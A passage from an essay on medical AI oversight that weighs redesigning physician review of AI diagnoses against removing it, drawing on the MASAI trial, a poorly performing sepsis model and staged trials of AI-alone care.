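Suppose a hospital finds that requiring physicians to approve every AI diagnosis makes results worse. Instead of dropping the requirement, it could show physicians only the cases where the AI is unsure, or have them record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and send disagreements to a second doctor. It could also let them overrule the AI only when they can name a relevant fact it didn't have, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. These changes might prevent many bad overrides while keeping a person who can stop the AI. The MASAI trial made a similar change, which greatly reduced radiologists' reading but kept a radiologist on every case. To justify removing the physician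 altogether, the hospital should compare the AI alone with the best of these alternatives, not just with the arrangement that failed.

Removing the reviewer would also mean replacing whatever else they did, such as noticing when the whole system has gone wrong. Physicians may not be very good at that either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on many patients, its AUC was only 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and routine use hadn't revealed the problem. Hospitals would need regular outside testing whether or not a physician checked each case.

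A hospital can begin to test AI alone without putting it in charge by recording the AI's decision before a physician sees the case, letting the physician decide as usual, and later checking which was right. Where the stakes are low and the results look good, the hospital could then randomly assign some patients to AI alone. Ranji wants real-world comparisons that measure patients' outcomes, and Khosla Ventures asks for experiments that put AI in control. A well-designed trial could satisfy both, though they would still disagree about what should happen until the results are in.

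Regulators will also have to decide what counts as a sufficient test. Owens reports that the FDA has published a discussion paper on evaluating generative AI somewhat like physicians. A evaluation based mainly on exams would be a poor guide, since the Oxford trial found that a chatbot's exam scores barely predicted how well people did with its help. But physicians also spend years practicing under supervision, and an equivalent for AI would produce much of the evidence this debate lacks.

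The right comparison also depends on what care the patient can get. AI alone has to beat a good doctor working with AI if the patient can see that doctor tomorrow, but it may only have to be better than waiting months or getting no care if those are the patient's alternatives.
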